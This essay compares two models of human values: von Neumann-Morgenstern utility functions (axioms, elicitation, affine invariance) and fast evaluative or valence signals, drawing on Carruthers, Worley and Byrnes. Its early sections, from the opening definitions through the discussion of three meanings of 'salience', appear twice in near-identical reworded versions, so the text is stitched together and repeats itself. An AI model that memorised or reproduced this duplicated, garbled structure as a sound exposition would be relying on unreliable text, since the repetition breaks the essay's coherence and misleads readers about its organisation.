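# Are human values low-level salience signals or a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function?

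## What a utility function is, and what an evaluative signal is

A person's values are what she cares about, such as her children, honesty, a quiet house or winning at chess. People disagree about what kind of thing these values are. Economists and decision theorists usually describe a person's choices with a utility function, a single assignment of numbers to outcomes that accounts for all of those choices. Neuroscientists and psychologists more often begin with evaluative signals, fast responses in the brain that mark something as good, bad or important before any deliberation. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, hold that human values are these signals or develop from them. Others treat a utility function as the right model of what people value, or as a standard that people's preferences ought to meet.

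Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, recounts that early in the twentieth century economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt that numbers for such a quantity made sense, and argued that people's choices were the only secure basis. Someone who picks tea over coffee shows that she prefers tea, but not that tea is worth 5 units to her. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced the numbers by deriving them from preferences between gambles.

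### Rankings are not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any numbers that put the cities in that order represent her ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 1,000. These numbers are called ordinal utilities. For a finite set of options, they exist exactly when the ranking compares every pair of options and has no cycles. They don't measure how much better one city is than another, so they are not enough to rank options whose outcomes depend on chance.

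The umbrella problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She likes being dry with her hands free best, being dry but carrying an umbrella second, and being wet least. The two sets of numbers below both match that ranking.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying umbrella | 5 | 4 |
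| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Average if she takes the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Average if she leaves it | 4 | 4.4 |

She should take the umbrella under the first set of numbers but leave it at home under the second. So averages can guide choices under risk only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the gaps a meaning by widening the menu. Their chooser ranks lotteries as well as sure outcomes, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≽ Y for "she finds X at least as good as Y", X ~ Y for "she is indifferent between them", and pX + (1−p)Y for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

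- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The traveller can rank Bangkok against Cardiff or call them equal, but "I have no view" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which Y ~ pX + (1−p)Z. Some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain.
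- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home.

People have disputed all four axioms. Completeness seems plausible when the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when someone has to rank two more literate people in the world against two more people who live to sixty. Whether it holds depends largely on what a preference is. If a preference is whatever a person would pick, completeness holds automatically, because she has to pick something, but if it is a judgement about the options, she may never have made one. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with intransitive preferences makes a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain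 to leave her poorer. Continuity seems to fail for people who would refuse any risk of death, however small, for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence without seeming irrational.

Suppose the traveller meets all four conditions anyway. Then there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its prizes, with their probabilities as weights:

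EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Conversely, anyone who always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of some fixed u satisfies the axioms. So a von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility function exists if and only if the four axioms hold.

To find the numbers, we assign 1 to the best outcome, Cardiff, and 0 to the worst, Amsterdam. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a 60% chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 0.6, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0. If she had been indifferent at a 5% chance instead, u(Bangkok) would be 0.05, barely above Amsterdam.

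That one answer commits her to preferences in choices she hasn't been asked about. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.3, so she must find it exactly as good as a 30% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. If that chance rises to 35%, she must prefer it to the coin flip. If she doesn't have these preferences, she violates at least one of the axioms.

The proof generalises the same procedure. Continuity guarantees that the chooser is indifferent between each outcome and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble. Ordinary probability arithmetic then reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The last step assumes that the chooser cares only about the final odds and not about how many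 draws it takes to settle them, which rules out a preference for suspense.

The choice of 0 and 1 was a convention. If u represents the traveller's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 3.4, still 60% of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. So VNM utility has no natural zero and no common unit between people. In the encyclopedia's illustration, two travellers could have identical preferences over every lottery even if the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

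A VNM utility function also need not be selfish. The outcomes can include a stranger's recovery or the survival of one's child, and a person who would die for her child can still satisfy the axioms. The theorem does not cover every decision, because it assumes the probabilities are known. A mountaineer who must guess at the weather does not know them, but Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers her case by deriving both utilities and degrees of belief from her preferences.

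### A description of choices, not of a mechanism

The proof doesn't require anything in the traveller's head to compute u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may legitimately calculate. *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) makes the point with a bank machine, which we can represent as a human teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

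In Meacham and Weisberg's other example, Sherlock Holmes has preferences that satisfy the axioms. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but keeps choosing acts that protect her. A representation theorem will assign him the same utilities as before, though they no longer describe what he wants. Meacham and Weisberg observe that ruling out such a mind requires a premise about psychology that the mathematics does not contain, though that premise may be true.

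Philosophers disagree about whether utility is psychologically real. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, separates this question from whether preferences define a person's utility function or only help an observer discover it. Utility might correspond to something psychological, such as strength of desire, or it might be merely a convenient way to represent preferences. Answers to the two questions can be combined in different ways. A functionalist, for example, can hold that utility is real and also partly defined by its role in preference. Discoveries about the brain matter a great deal to someone who thinks u measures desire, but for someone who thinks u only represents preferences, no such discovery could show that people lack a utility function, so long as their preferences obey the axioms.

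### Evaluative signals, reward and value functions

An evaluative signal is an event in a brain, with a time and a duration. Its defining feature is that it comes before deliberation. For example, someone opens a carton of milk and recoils before she has thought "this has gone off". The recoil has a valence, meaning that it is negative to some degree. The definition leaves open whether such signals also come before awareness.

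Valence and VNM utility are both expressed as numbers, but only valence has a meaningful sign. Negative valence means that the milk is bad, not merely worse than the orange juice next to it. The zero point of a VNM function is arbitrary, so a utility of 0 for Amsterdam doesn't show whether the traveller would love or dread a week there. An evaluative signal also concerns only what is in front of someone, or in her thoughts, at a given moment, while a VNM function covers every lottery over the outcomes, including those she will never consider.

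Much of the vocabulary for connecting momentary signals with longer-run aims comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The feedback is called reward. In course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019), the intuition offered for it is pleasure or pain: a single number at each time step, which defines the good and bad events for the learner. The learner's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the long run as a discounted sum,

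r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ nears 1 the learner becomes far-sighted.

The value function is the expected size of this sum from a given state onwards, for a given way of behaving. If γ is 0.9, a visit to the dentist that brings rewards of −1, −1 and then +10 is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 at the outset, even though it begins unpleasantly. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, quoted in *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020), call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are only predictions of reward. They add that values nevertheless matter more when one makes decisions.

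A learner's value function is different from a VNM utility function, though teaching materials sometimes conflate them, as when slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) refer to "a value or utility function". The learner's estimate of its value function is a forecast that can be wrong, while a VNM utility function only summarises preferences. Reward also differs from VNM utility because its zero point matters. A learner that receives −1 for every step in a maze, and nothing once it leaves, will learn to get out fast. If 2 is added to every step's reward, it will learn to stay in forever. Adding 2 to every number in a VNM utility function changes no preferences. Neither function is by definition the same thing as a person's values, and the parties disagree about whether one of them is a good model of those values.

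### Three meanings of "salience"

In its plain sense, salience is how strongly something draws attention. It has no positive or negative sign, so a wasp and a slice of cake can be equally salient even though we want to avoid the wasp and eat the cake.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses "incentive salience" for something narrower, the "wanting" that makes a cue attractive, as distinct from the pleasure of the reward itself. If the smell of coffee draws someone to the kitchen, the smell has incentive salience no matter how the coffee tastes.

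People also use "salient" to mean that something matters to someone, even if it rarely draws their attention. A woman may go weeks without thinking about a promise to a dead friend, though it is among the things she cares about most.

What the thesis that values are salience signals claims depends on what "salience" means. If it means mattering, the thesis is nearly a tautology. If it means attention, a car alarm would be one of the values of everyone who notices it, and I doubt that any defender of the thesis wants that. The interesting versions are about incentive salience or signed valence. They make claims about the brain, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

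## What a utility function is, and what an evaluative signal is

A person's values are the things she cares about, such as her children, honesty, a quiet house or winning at chess. Researchers disagree about what kind of thing these values are. Economists and decision theorists usually describe a person's choices with a utility function, a single assignment of numbers to outcomes that accounts for all of those choices. Neuroscientists and psychologists more often begin with evaluative signals, fast responses in the brain that mark something as good, bad or important before any deliberation. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, hold that human values are these signals or grow out of them. Others treat a utility function as the right model of what people value, or as a standard that people's preferences ought to meet.

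For classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham, "utility" meant pleasure or happiness. Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt that numbers for such a quantity made sense, and argued that people's choices were the only secure basis, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts. Someone who picks tea over coffee shows which she prefers, but not that tea is worth 5 units to her. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought the numbers back by deriving them from preferences between gambles.

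### Rankings are not enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 1,000, represent her ranking. These numbers are called ordinal utilities. For a finite set of options, they exist exactly when the ranking covers every pair of options and has no cycles. They don't show how much better one city is than another, so they are not enough to rank options whose outcomes depend on chance.

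The umbrella problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She prefers being dry with her hands free to being dry with an umbrella, and prefers either to being wet. Here are two sets of numbers that fit that ranking.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 8 |
| Dry, carrying umbrella | 5 | 4 |
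| Wet | 0 | 2 |
| Average if she takes the umbrella | 5 | 4 |
| Average if she leaves it | 4 | 4.4 |

With the first set she should take the umbrella, and with the second she should leave it at home. So averages can guide choices under risk only if the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the gaps a meaning by widening the menu. Their chooser ranks lotteries as well as sure outcomes, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Write X ≽ Y for "she finds X at least as good as Y", X ~ Y for "she is indifferent between them", and pX + (1−p)Y for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

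- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The traveller can rank Bangkok against Cardiff or call them equal, but "I have no view" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which Y ~ pX + (1−p)Z. Some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain.
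- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1−p)Z ≽ pY + (1−p)Z. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home.

People have disputed all four axioms. Completeness seems plausible when the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when someone has to rank two more literate people in the world against two more people who live to sixty. Whether it holds depends largely on what a preference is. If a preference is whatever a person would pick, completeness holds automatically because she has to pick something, but if it is a judgement, she may never have made one. A common defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together are certain to leave the trader poorer. Continuity seems to fail for people who would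 accept no risk of death for $10, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, those same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. In the 1950s the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence without seeming irrational.

Suppose the traveller meets all four conditions anyway. Then there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the utilities of its prizes, with their probabilities as weights:

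EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Conversely, anyone who always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of some fixed u satisfies the axioms. So a von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility function exists if and only if the four axioms hold.

We can find the numbers by assigning 1 to the best outcome, Cardiff, and 0 to the worst, Amsterdam. We then offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and vary the probability until she is indifferent between the two. If she is indifferent at a 60% chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 0.6, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0. If she were instead indifferent at a 5% chance, u(Bangkok) would be 0.05, only slightly above Amsterdam's utility.

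That one answer also determines how she must rank other gambles she hasn't been asked about. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.3, so she must find it exactly as good as a 30% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, and worse than a 35% chance. If she doesn't, her preferences violate at least one axiom.

The proof generalises the same procedure. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has an equivalent gamble between the best and the worst outcomes. Independence allows each prize in a complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble. Ordinary probability arithmetic then reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. The last step assumes that the chooser cares only about the final odds and not about the number of draws, which rules out a taste for suspense.

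The choice of 0 and 1 was a convention. If u represents the traveller's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok becomes 3.4, which is still 60% of the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. VNM utility therefore has no natural zero and no common unit between people. In the encyclopedia's example, two travellers could have identical preferences over every lottery even though the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other.

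A VNM utility function need not be selfish. The outcomes can include a stranger's recovery or the survival of one's child, and a person who would die for her child can satisfy the axioms just as a miser can. The theorem does not cover every decision, because it assumes the probabilities are known. A mountaineer who must guess at the weather does not know them. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers such cases by deriving both utilities and degrees of belief from a person's preferences.

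### A description of choices, not of a mechanism

The proof doesn't require anything in the traveller's head to compute u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may legitimately calculate. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) make the point in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* by noting that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though the machine isn't human.

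In their other example, Sherlock Holmes has preferences that satisfy the axioms. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but he still chooses the acts that protect her. A representation theorem will assign him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants. Perhaps no mind could have preferences so disconnected from its beliefs and desires, but as Meacham and Weisberg observe, that is a premise about psychology that the mathematics does not contain.

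Philosophers disagree about what a utility function is. In *Decision Theory*, Lara Buchak separates two questions: whether preferences define a person's utility function or only help an observer discover it, and whether utility is something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, or merely a convenient way to represent preferences. A functionalist can hold both that utility is real and that it is partly defined by its role in preference. Discoveries about the brain matter a great deal to those who think utility measures desire, but on the view that it merely represents preferences, no such discovery could show that people lack a utility function, so long as their preferences obey the axioms.

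### Evaluative signals, reward and value functions

An evaluative signal is an event in a brain, with a time and a duration, and its defining feature is that it occurs before deliberation. For example, someone opens a carton of milk and recoils before she has thought "this has gone off". The recoil has a valence, meaning a direction, here negative, and a strength. The definition leaves open whether such signals also come before awareness.

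Researchers put numbers on both valence and VNM utility, which makes it easy to miss that only valence has a meaningful sign. Negative valence marks the milk as bad, not merely worse than the orange juice next to it. But giving Amsterdam a utility of 0 doesn't show whether the traveller would love or dread a week there. An evaluative signal also concerns only what is in front of someone, or in her thoughts, at a given moment, while a VNM function covers every lottery over the outcomes, including those she will never consider.

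Much of the vocabulary for connecting momentary signals with longer-run aims comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Researchers call the feedback reward. In course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019), the intuition for it is pleasure or pain: a single number at each time step, which defines the good and bad events for the learner. The learner's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the long run as a discounted sum,

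r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ nears 1 the learner becomes far-sighted.

The value function is the expected size of this sum from a given state onwards, for a given way of behaving. Suppose a visit to the dentist brings rewards of −1, −1 and then +10. With γ at 0.9, the visit is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 at the outset, even though it starts unpleasantly. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) quotes a passage in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are only predictions of reward. They add that people nevertheless care more about values when making and evaluating decisions.

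The value function is not a VNM utility function, though the names are easy to confuse, and slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use both "value" and "utility" for the value function. A learner's estimate of its value function is a forecast that can be wrong, whereas a VNM utility function only summarises preferences. The zero point also matters for reward. A learner in a maze that receives −1 for every step, and nothing once it leaves, will learn to get out fast. Adding 2 to every step's reward would teach it to stay in forever, whereas adding 2 to every number in a VNM utility function changes no preferences. Neither the value function nor the VNM utility function is by definition the same thing as a person's values, and the parties disagree partly about whether either is a good model of them.

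### Three meanings of "salience"

Salience, in the ordinary sense, is how strongly something draws attention. It doesn't indicate whether the thing is good or bad. A wasp and a slice of cake can be equally salient, even to someone who wants to eat the cake and avoid the wasp.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses "incentive salience" in a narrower sense, to mean the "wanting" that makes a cue attractive, as distinct from the pleasure of the reward itself. The smell of coffee that draws someone to the kitchen has incentive salience, regardless of how the coffee tastes.

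People also call a thing salient when they mean that it matters to someone. A thing can be salient in this sense and rarely draw the person's attention. For example, a woman may not think for weeks about a promise to a dead friend, though it is among the things she cares about most.

The meaning of the thesis that values are salience signals depends on what "salience" means. If it means mattering, the thesis is nearly a tautology. If it means attracting attention, a car alarm would count as a value for everyone who notices it, which defenders of the thesis presumably don't intend. The interesting versions concern incentive salience or signed valence, and experiments can provide evidence about these claims because they are about the brain.

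Attention alone can still produce preferences that no utility function represents. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have argued that preferences may properly follow whatever feature stands out in a comparison. Suppose a buyer notices speed when she compares car A with car B, safety when she compares B with C, and beauty when she compares A with C. She may then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no utility function can represent, not even an ordinal one. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described option shouldn't vary with the alternatives. If the context really changes how she sees the car, the car's description should include that. This preserves transitivity, but someone who redescribes the options after every apparent violation will never find a real one, and Buchak warns that such interpretations end up uninformative.

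### Three claims that sound alike

"People have utility functions" can be an empirical claim that people's actual preferences satisfy the axioms, or come close enough for a utility function to predict what they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, the theory makes faulty predictions in many real-life situations. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of people who know what is in their best interest but give in to temptation.

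It can also be a normative claim that people should have preferences of this kind. Inaccurate predictions wouldn't refute that claim, just as common mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic. As *Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* notes, many of economists' generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how people rationally ought to choose, whereas chemists' generalisations about molecules only describe how they behave.

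The claim that a person's values are identical with a utility function goes further than either. The traveller's preferences might fit u perfectly even if she values Cardiff for her sister's company and the number 1 only records where that puts Cardiff on her list. Getting from the theorem to identity requires the Reality Condition, which says that whoever can be represented as having a utility function really has it. Meacham and Weisberg doubt that preferences alone could settle what someone believes and desires, because emotions also influence preferences. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk.

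The difference matters most for people who break the axioms. Buchak distinguishes two instructions in the phrase "maximise expected utility". The first is to have preferences that maximise the expectation of some utility function, which amounts to obeying the axioms. The second is to maximise the expectation of the utility function you already have, which presupposes that you have one even when you fail to follow it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not provide such a function for a person whose preferences violate an axiom. Anyone who thinks that people have a utility function but follow it badly must therefore base it on something other than their choices, perhaps the strength of their desires. Evaluative signals are one candidate for what that strength consists in.

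## The view that values are built from fast evaluative signals

People who violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms still want some things more than others, and several writers attribute these differences in wanting to evaluative signals. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence is a single natural kind, meaning a category that exists however people sort things, such as gold. If he is right, the relief of a cold drink, the misery of grief and the appeal of a half-formed plan all share valence, which seems to help motivate every kind of intentional action.

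### A common scale

*Values, Valence, and Alignment*, by the AI alignment writer G Gordon Worley III, builds on Carruthers's evidence and quotes much of it, including the finding that the painkiller Tylenol dulls grief and even pleasure as well as physical pain. Expectations also affect both pain and pleasure. People feel a pain more when they expect it to be bad, they enjoy something more when they expect to enjoy it, and a moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who was braced for worse.

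This evidence is suggestive at best, because one cause can affect two different things, as alcohol impairs both balance and memory. The more persuasive argument is about the role of valence in choice. Suppose a woman is choosing between a cheap flat on a noisy street and an expensive one beside a park. Rent, noise and trees have no common unit. But if each produces some positive or negative valence when she imagines living there, the valences can add up to an overall response to each flat, which she can then compare. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, holds that people generally choose the option with the highest overall valence, unless that option conflicts with a goal they already have. Many researchers therefore call valence a common currency.

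Carruthers now thinks "common scale" may be the better term. The brain handles positive and negative valence in largely separate networks, so the two don't lie on one line with a midpoint, but they can still be compared directly. That is enough for choosing a flat, though the separate networks don't fit easily with the claim that valence is one kind of thing. A conference abstract, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), reports widespread disagreement about the nature of valence.

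Anyone who holds this view also has to explain how a signal that evolved for food and injury could come to cover honesty or chess. Carruthers appeals to learning. Natural selection fixed the value of some things, including food for the hungry, tissue damage and, in humans, the admiration or hatred of other people. Other things acquire valence because they predict these. Someone who vomits the morning after eating chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks. Most learning is more gradual. If an apple tastes better than expected, the difference raises the value that the brain has stored for apples. Progress towards a goal also produces positive valence, so a chess player could come to want a sound pawn structure.

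People also do things they don't feel like doing. Carruthers accepts, in a passage that Worley quotes, that people can act on goals without support from their feelings at the time. But he suggests that valence drove the decisions to adopt those goals. Beliefs can also influence what people do by changing valence. A wine tastes better to someone who expects it to be good, and jumping out of an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the jumper believes the parachute works. Similarly, a conviction that lying is wrong could change how a convenient lie feels to someone considering it. So values could be built from fast signals and still reflect considerable thought.

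### Does valence represent value, or is it value?

Carruthers thinks that valence represents value. When a thirsty person enjoys a cold drink, the pleasure is how the drink's goodness appears to her, and she needs no concept of goodness to feel it. In another passage that Worley quotes, he compares this with number. An animal can see that there are about thirty dots on a screen, and can tell them from forty though not from thirty-five, without having the concept of thirty. Carruthers rejects what he calls the hedonic account, on which value simply is valence and the drink is good for her just because it feels good.

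Carruthers uses "value" to mean adaptive value, roughly what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Valence guides decisions well because it carries information about adaptive value, and on the theories of representation he favours, that means it represents adaptive value. Valence can therefore be wrong, as when fresh chicken seems disgusting. But a woman who has decided not to have children and cares most about her garden and her friends isn't mistaken about her values merely because they do little for her genes. Her values seem closer to how things strike her than to the adaptive value her feelings evolved to track. So Carruthers could be right about what valence represents without having shown what a person's values are.

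The philosophers Barlassina and Hayward propose that valence is a command about one's own experience, either "more of this" or "less of this". If every decision rests on such commands, a father who pulls his son out of a pond does it to end his own fear. On Carruthers's account, valence represents things as good or bad, and the father is responding to the danger to his son. As evidence, Carruthers cites the way people stare at a gruesome accident. A command to have less of the experience should make them look away, whereas a representation of something bad would hold their attention, because bad events are worth knowing about. Curiosity might also explain the staring. Barlassina argues that the command theory better explains how people decide by imagining experiences. Carruthers answers that people evaluate what they imagine, such as an approaching bear, not the act of imagining it.

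### Values as something the brain constructs

Worley accepts much of this evidence but thinks Carruthers has the explanation backwards, because Carruthers explains valence in terms of value, which is the more complex of the two. Worley doesn't accept the hedonic account either, because it equates value with valence and leaves no room for the brain to compute value from valence. He proposes instead that values are "the experience of computing the aggregation of valence signals".

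Worley pictures the brain as many control systems arranged in rough layers. Each one keeps some quantity near a set point, as a thermostat does with temperature, and valence is the feedback about whether the quantity is moving toward or away from that point. A person experiences the combined result and calls it caring about something. Worley thinks that Carruthers's arguments against the hedonic account overlook that a combination can behave very differently from its parts, just as planets sometimes appear to reverse across the sky although no part of the solar system moves backwards.

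A case Barlassina raised against Carruthers's theory illustrates this. A crowd applauds a general and a saint, and both feel proud. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified by his because he believes a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers replies that the saint responds positively to his achievements and strongly negatively to his own pride. Those two responses are enough to make him act like a man devoted to a principle.

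Worley turns the account into a formal model with four steps:

1. The world could be in many possible states, and a person perceives each of them in her own way.
2. She has many valence functions, each of which takes a perceived state and returns a number. Worley thinks of each function as one control system in her brain.
3. An aggregation function combines all these numbers into one. Worley calls the result her preference function.
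4. She ranks one state at least as high as another when its combined number is at least as high.

Here is an invented example with three valence functions and two ways of spending an evening.

| | Quiet night at home | Dinner with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | −1 | +3 |
| Tiredness | +2 | −3 |
| Company | 0 | +2 |
| Sum | +1 | +2 |
| Lowest of the three | −1 | −3 |

Worley doesn't specify the aggregation function. If the brain adds the numbers, this person prefers dinner, but if only the most negative number counts, she prefers to stay at home. Even a neuroscientist who had measured every valence signal in her brain couldn't tell which evening she preferred without knowing how the signals combine.

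Worley points out other defects himself. The model ranks every possible state of the world, which no brain could do; a real person compares a few options. It also leaves out time, although a person's situation changes while she is comparing her options. It doesn't separate her inclinations at one moment from lasting or ideal values, though Worley suspects that lasting values may be something people attribute to themselves afterwards. He only sketches an argument for the constructive account, and describes his work as a bet that neuroscience will prove it correct.

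A commenter on Worley's post raised what seems to me a harder problem. People with a button that pumped heroin into their brains might behave as if they wanted heroin, yet most people now don't want anyone to drug them to maximise a neural signal. The commenter concludes that people don't optimise valence. Instead, valence trained them, and the training left them with preferences of their own, including the preference to refuse heroin. Worley replied that a detailed model of the brain would at least require weaker assumptions than inferring values from behaviour alone. But that doesn't remove the difficulty for his model, in which the functions give the valence a person has in a given state, so life on heroin could rank near the top for her. One repair is to use the valence that the thought of heroin has for her now, and Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI alignment, has an account of this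 kind.

### From a thought to an action

Byrnes (2023) opens his *Valence series* with the example of a person thinking "I could open the window right now". In his model, one part of the brain produces the thought and another part assigns it a number called valence, which is roughly how motivating or aversive the thought feels. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and the person will probably get up and open the window. If it is negative, the thought disappears and a new one, partly random, takes its place.

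Carruthers uses the word "valence" somewhat differently. For him, it is the pleasant or unpleasant part of a feeling, and the urge to act is separate. Seeing a bear causes both the badness of fear and the urge to run, and the urge doesn't depend on the badness. Byrnes's valence is closer to wanting. If an addict craves a drug she no longer enjoys, Byrnes would presumably say that the thought of taking it has high valence, whereas Carruthers would say that her urge bypasses valence, at least at first. So evidence for one account isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

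Planning ahead works in much the same way as opening a window. In *Valence & Normativity*, the second post in the series, Byrnes describes someone who likes the thought of a sandwich for dinner. She can't act on that thought directly, but she can act on the more concrete thought of walking to Saul's and eating a sandwich there. That thought is probably appealing too, because it includes the sandwich.

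Efforts to prevent bad futures are harder to explain this way, because a thought with negative valence tends to vanish before it leads to a plan. Byrnes agrees that this often happens, and connects it with people's reluctance to think about how their plans might fail. When people do act to prevent something bad, they have sometimes reframed the goal as achieving something good. Someone who is demoralised by the thought of losing a war, for example, may think about winning it instead and find that motivating.

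Byrnes concludes that valence is "the very substance out of which all normativity is built", where normativity covers every judgement about what is good or what one ought to do. He compares this to the claim that bacteria are made of atoms, which is true but leaves most of biology unexplained. Valence seems to belong to things in the world because people only encounter the world through their thoughts. Someone who likes the moon feels that the moon itself is cool, but her brain has only learned to raise the valence of thoughts that involve it.

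### One gym, two valences

In another of Byrnes's examples, going to the gym appeals to a person when she thinks of it as keeping her New Year's resolution, but not when she thinks of the gym as loud, cold and smelly.

Byrnes proposes that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with weights that depend on what the person is attending to. For example, the valence of imagining a teddy bear on a bed depends on her valences for that particular bear, for teddy bears in general and for fuzzy things. To apply this to the gym, suppose that keeping the resolution has a valence of +6 and the noise, cold and smell together have a valence of −5. If 70% of her attention is on the resolution, the thought of going has a valence of

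0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2.7

and if only 10% is, it has a valence of

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.9

The gym and her valences for its parts are the same in both cases. The plan becomes attractive once the resolution gets more than 5/11 of her attention, or about 45%. If staying on the sofa has a valence of +1, she ranks the gym above the sofa at one moment and below it at the next. A VNM utility function assigns an outcome one number regardless of how she is thinking about it.

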